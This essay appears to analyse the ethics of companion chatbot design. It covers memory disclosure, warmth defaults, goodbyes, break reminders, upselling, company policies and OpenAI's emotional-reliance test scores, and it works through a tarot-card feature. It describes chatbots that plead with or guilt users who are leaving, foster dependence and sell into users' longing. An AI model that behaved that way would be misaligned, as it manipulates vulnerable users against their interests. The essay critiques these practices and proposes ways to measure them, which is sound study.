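When a chatbot tells a user that she hides how tired she is, she can't know whether the remark is based on a saved note, a guess or nothing. A small link reading "From your chat on 3 March" would help. The software can produce such links fairly reliably for saved notes, since it records which notes it added to the prompt. But the links can't show whether the model relied on those notes.

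Guesses are harder to handle because they have no saved note to link to. The team could instruct the model to phrase them as questions, such as "Are you tired tonight?", and have the software store the answer as something the user said.

The links would add clutter, and they might spoil the mood or make people uneasy. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated chatbots that quietly used their personal details no creepier than a chatbot that had none. Showing the source could change that by reminding users that the company keeps a file on them. But if users like a feature only while they can't see how it works, the company has a poor case for hiding it.

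### Simulated care by default

Joshi and colleagues suggest offering a version of the chatbot without the social and emotional features, possibly as the default. OpenAI's essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* describes a milder approach. The company wants ChatGPT to be warm by default "without seeking to form emotional bonds", and to have no invented backstory, romantic interests or fear of death, since these would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion".

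That default is sensible for a general-purpose chatbot, whose user may only want help with a spreadsheet, but it would be odd for a companion app, whose customers want company. A companion app's team could show new users a few sample replies, such as "Good to see you" and "I missed you", explain that the second is pretence, and let them choose. Users should be able to change their choice later without losing the character's memory.

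Removing all warmth would remove most of the comfort. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a formal assistant reduced loneliness by about a quarter as much as a warm companion did. Dropping only the claims to have feelings may be a good compromise, but the main trial of warmth varied those claims and warmth together, so it doesn't show how much comfort or attachment would remain. Attachment in that trial peaked at a moderately warm setting, so making an effusive chatbot only somewhat less warm could increase users' attachment to it.

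### Goodbyes and breaks

The safest reply to "I'm off to bed" is a short goodnight. Joshi and colleagues advise against simulating distress or guilt by default when someone leaves, and they want a button for reporting a chatbot that keeps resisting. Designers would lose little engagement, since even the curiosity hook kept users talking to the companion Jessie for less than a minute and a half longer. Users who want a fictional character to beg them to stay could turn that on.

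When a goodbye suggests that the user may be suicidal, the chatbot should ask directly about her safety and help her reach a person. A team therefore can't use one fixed reply to every goodbye.

Break reminders need similar care. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's reminders help keep users' time "intentional and balanced", but Joshi and colleagues criticise a reminder that appeared after prolonged use. "Keep chatting" was on a large black button, while the alternative, "This was helpful", was small text with no button around it. Users couldn't tell from those words that selecting them would lead out of the conversation.

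OpenAI could give its pop-up reminder two buttons of the same size, reading "Keep chatting" and "Stop for now". They would be easy to build, and they would make it clear how to stop while keeping it easy to continue, which OpenAI could fairly say is what most interrupted users want to do. OpenAI could randomly show users either the old design or the new one and count how many stop. If many more people stopped with equal buttons, the old design was working against the reminder's stated purpose, and fixing it would mean accepting less chat time.

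### Unprompted messages

A reminder is easy to defend if the user asked for it and chose the time, but a message the software sends because she has been visiting less is much harder to defend, especially if it reads like affection. Rewards for daily visits raise the same problem. Joshi and colleagues accept that these rewards can be harmless, but say they should mainly serve the user, who should know what they are for and be able to opt out.

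A company that asks users to opt in will lose some return visits. Some people who would have enjoyed a surprise message could also miss out, such as a widower whose phone is silent all day. He could choose "Message me sometimes, between nine and six", and the software could stop after he ignored two messages in a row. Message previews on a locked phone should leave out private matters, since other people may see them.

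### Selling inside an intimate conversation

Joshi and colleagues recommend keeping the user's bond with the chatbot out of sales messages, labelling paid content, and telling users what each price plan includes before they subscribe. They object to how ChatGPT counted down the remaining messages with a better model and invited the user to upgrade "to keep the conversation going". This is only mildly annoying in a chat about tax, but it puts real pressure on a user to pay if the messages run out while she is describing a miscarriage.

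A more defensible app would show the limit at the start, let her finish the conversation, and keep its offers on an account page. The company would pay for the extra computing and would probably sell fewer subscriptions, because people are most willing to pay when they badly want the next reply. De Freitas told Karpas that the choice ultimately lies with the app's maker when it has an incentive to manipulate, although users who notice may eventually leave. A careful company could lose business to less restrained competitors, which is a good argument for rules that bind every company.

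### What companies promise and what they test

OpenAI publishes a rulebook for its models called the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company commits to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with under-18s or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships.

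These commitments are fairly specific, but OpenAI decides which time counts as beneficial. OpenAI also says that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. The layout of a break reminder would presumably fall outside the spec too.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a description of the character it wants them to have. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company says it wants Claude to be honest and thoughtful and to care about the world, as well as being very helpful. Explaining some of the thinking in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell says that people dislike being manipulated and like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic", and that telling someone a hard truth can be a way of caring for them. A chatbot with this character would have no reason to plead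 with a user who was leaving. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether a chatbot is thoughtful than whether it pleads.

The Replika app that Joshi and colleagues examined promised care, rewarded daily visits, and kept showing a banner for its paid version. A company that sells companionship can't promise to avoid emotional bonds, but it could promise that its characters won't plead with users who are leaving or discourage them from seeing friends, and anyone could test whether the characters do either.

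OpenAI reports tests of emotional reliance, including one introduced in October 2025 to check whether replies broke its policies on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that compliance had risen from 50% to 97%, and that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment. At the same rate, today's 1.2 billion weekly users would include 1.8 million people with heightened attachment.

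A harder version of the test uses simulated users who try to draw the model into bad replies over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, which became ChatGPT's default model for paying customers in August, and for its predecessor. The older model complied with the policy in 98.9% of its replies and Sol in 96.1%, so the share of replies that broke the policy rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. At those rates, a test conversation with 50 replies would contain about two bad replies with Sol, while the older model would give about one in every two such conversations.

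OpenAI calls the two models "largely comparable" on these tests, apart from a significant decline on self-harm. It saw no increase in bad replies in trials with real users. It chose difficult cases for the tests, so the rates don't describe ordinary chats. It has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does better than Sol on emotional reliance in its tests for under-18s.

All these tests check the model's replies against OpenAI's own policy. They can't show whether users become dependent, and they would not detect harm from a product's notifications and prices if its replies were harmless.

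### A tarot card at eleven at night

Suppose a companion app adds a daily tarot reading. In May, a user told her companion that her boyfriend, Daniel, had left her. At eleven one night in July, she gets a notification that reads "Tonight's cards have something to tell you about Daniel." She opens the app and sees three cards. The companion interprets two of them, mentioning how hard Sundays have been. The third is face down, with the caption "Does he still think of you? Reveal for $0.99."

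The table applies the three main views to each part of the feature.

| Part of the feature | Feigned understanding is manipulation | Comfort and play | It depends on how attachment is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cards | Acceptable if the app says they are random | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The remembered breakup | Wrong, because the cards get credit for a saved note | Acceptable if she asked for it | Acceptable as help, wrong as bait |
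| The message at eleven | Wrong, because it claims the cards know something | Acceptable if she chose it | Wrong, because it uses the breakup to bring her back |
| The paid card | Wrong, because the company has no such insight to sell | Acceptable if she knew the price and the game | Wrong, because it sells to her longing for Daniel |

Even people who defend chatbots as comfort and play should reject this version, because their defence depends on consent and she had agreed to very little of this. She told her companion about Daniel because she was upset, she didn't ask for a message at night, and she saw the price only after reading two cards.

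The team could keep the game and change nearly everything around it. The user would open the reading herself, or set a reminder that reads only "Your daily cards are ready." The app would explain that it draws the cards at random, and would show all three cards. The companion would ask what she wanted to think about. If she named the breakup, it could use her saved notes, with a link to the conversation in May. It might ask what she would do if Daniel rang, but would not predict whether he would. The reading would end after the third card, and the app would not offer another draw on the same question.

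It could still charge for tarot, for example through a monthly plan with extra decks, sold on a separate page. This would probably bring in much less. If 10,000 people take the reading each night and 4% of them pay for the last card, the company earns about $400 a night, or $12,000 a month. To match that with a $4 monthly plan, it would need about 3,000 subscribers, nearly a third of those who take the reading.

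The company should also find out who was paying. If the same 400 people bought the card every night, each was spending about $30 a month. On the $4 plan, they would pay $1,600 between them. The company would give up more than $10,000 a month, but all of that money had come from the people who found it hardest to leave the card face down.

### What to measure

Before launch, the team could say goodbye to the chatbot several hundred times, using different characters and simulated users, and count how often it tries to prolong the conversation. Some of the simulated users should mention a bereavement or a breakup, since the model may respond to them differently. The team could then offer the tarot feature to a random half of a group of volunteers, and keep comparing the two halves for some months after launch.

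Time after goodbye is the easiest thing to measure. The team would record how many seconds and messages follow a user's first clear farewell, and how often the user has to repeat it. Some delay is normal because people exchange pleasantries, so these numbers are useful mainly in comparison with those from the group without the feature.

Regret takes longer to appear. Akbulut and colleagues asked about it at the end of their five-day trial and found no clear difference between the personalised chatbots and the plain one. A product team could ask a week and a month after the reading, when the user has seen her bank statement and knows whether Daniel rang. It could ask whether she is glad she took the reading, glad she paid and glad she confided in the companion.

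To find out whether the app replaces contact with other people, the team could ask users how often they met or phoned someone in the past week. It could also borrow a question from Akbulut and colleagues about how comfortable people feel asking friends for advice. Reading users' call logs would be more precise, but it would invade their privacy.

Designers need to analyze heavy users separately. If a feature keeps 1% of users up for two extra hours a night and has no effect on the rest, average use rises by only 1.2 minutes. Small pilots can miss these users altogether. If a feature seriously harms one user in 500, a pilot with 200 people has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. A pilot would need about 1,500 people for a 95% chance of including at least one.

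Satisfaction ratings would not show most of this. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people found the chatbot more useful and competent with every session, even when it remembered nothing about them. A company that added memory and compared ratings before and after would have credited memory with an improvement that came from familiarity. After five days, participants were also more willing to say it was acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. Users' approval may therefore grow partly because they have got used to the product, and the people it has driven away usually don't answer the survey.

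Retention is just as ambiguous. Two women may both open the tarot reading thirty nights in a row, one because it is a pleasant end to the day and the other because she can't sleep until she has asked about Daniel. The company's records would look the same for both. The team would learn much more by asking each of them to skip a week and then asking how it went.

The team should decide in advance which results would make it withdraw the feature, such as a clear drop in how often heavy users see their friends. Once the last card is earning $12,000 a month, people at the company will find it much easier to call a bad result inconclusive.
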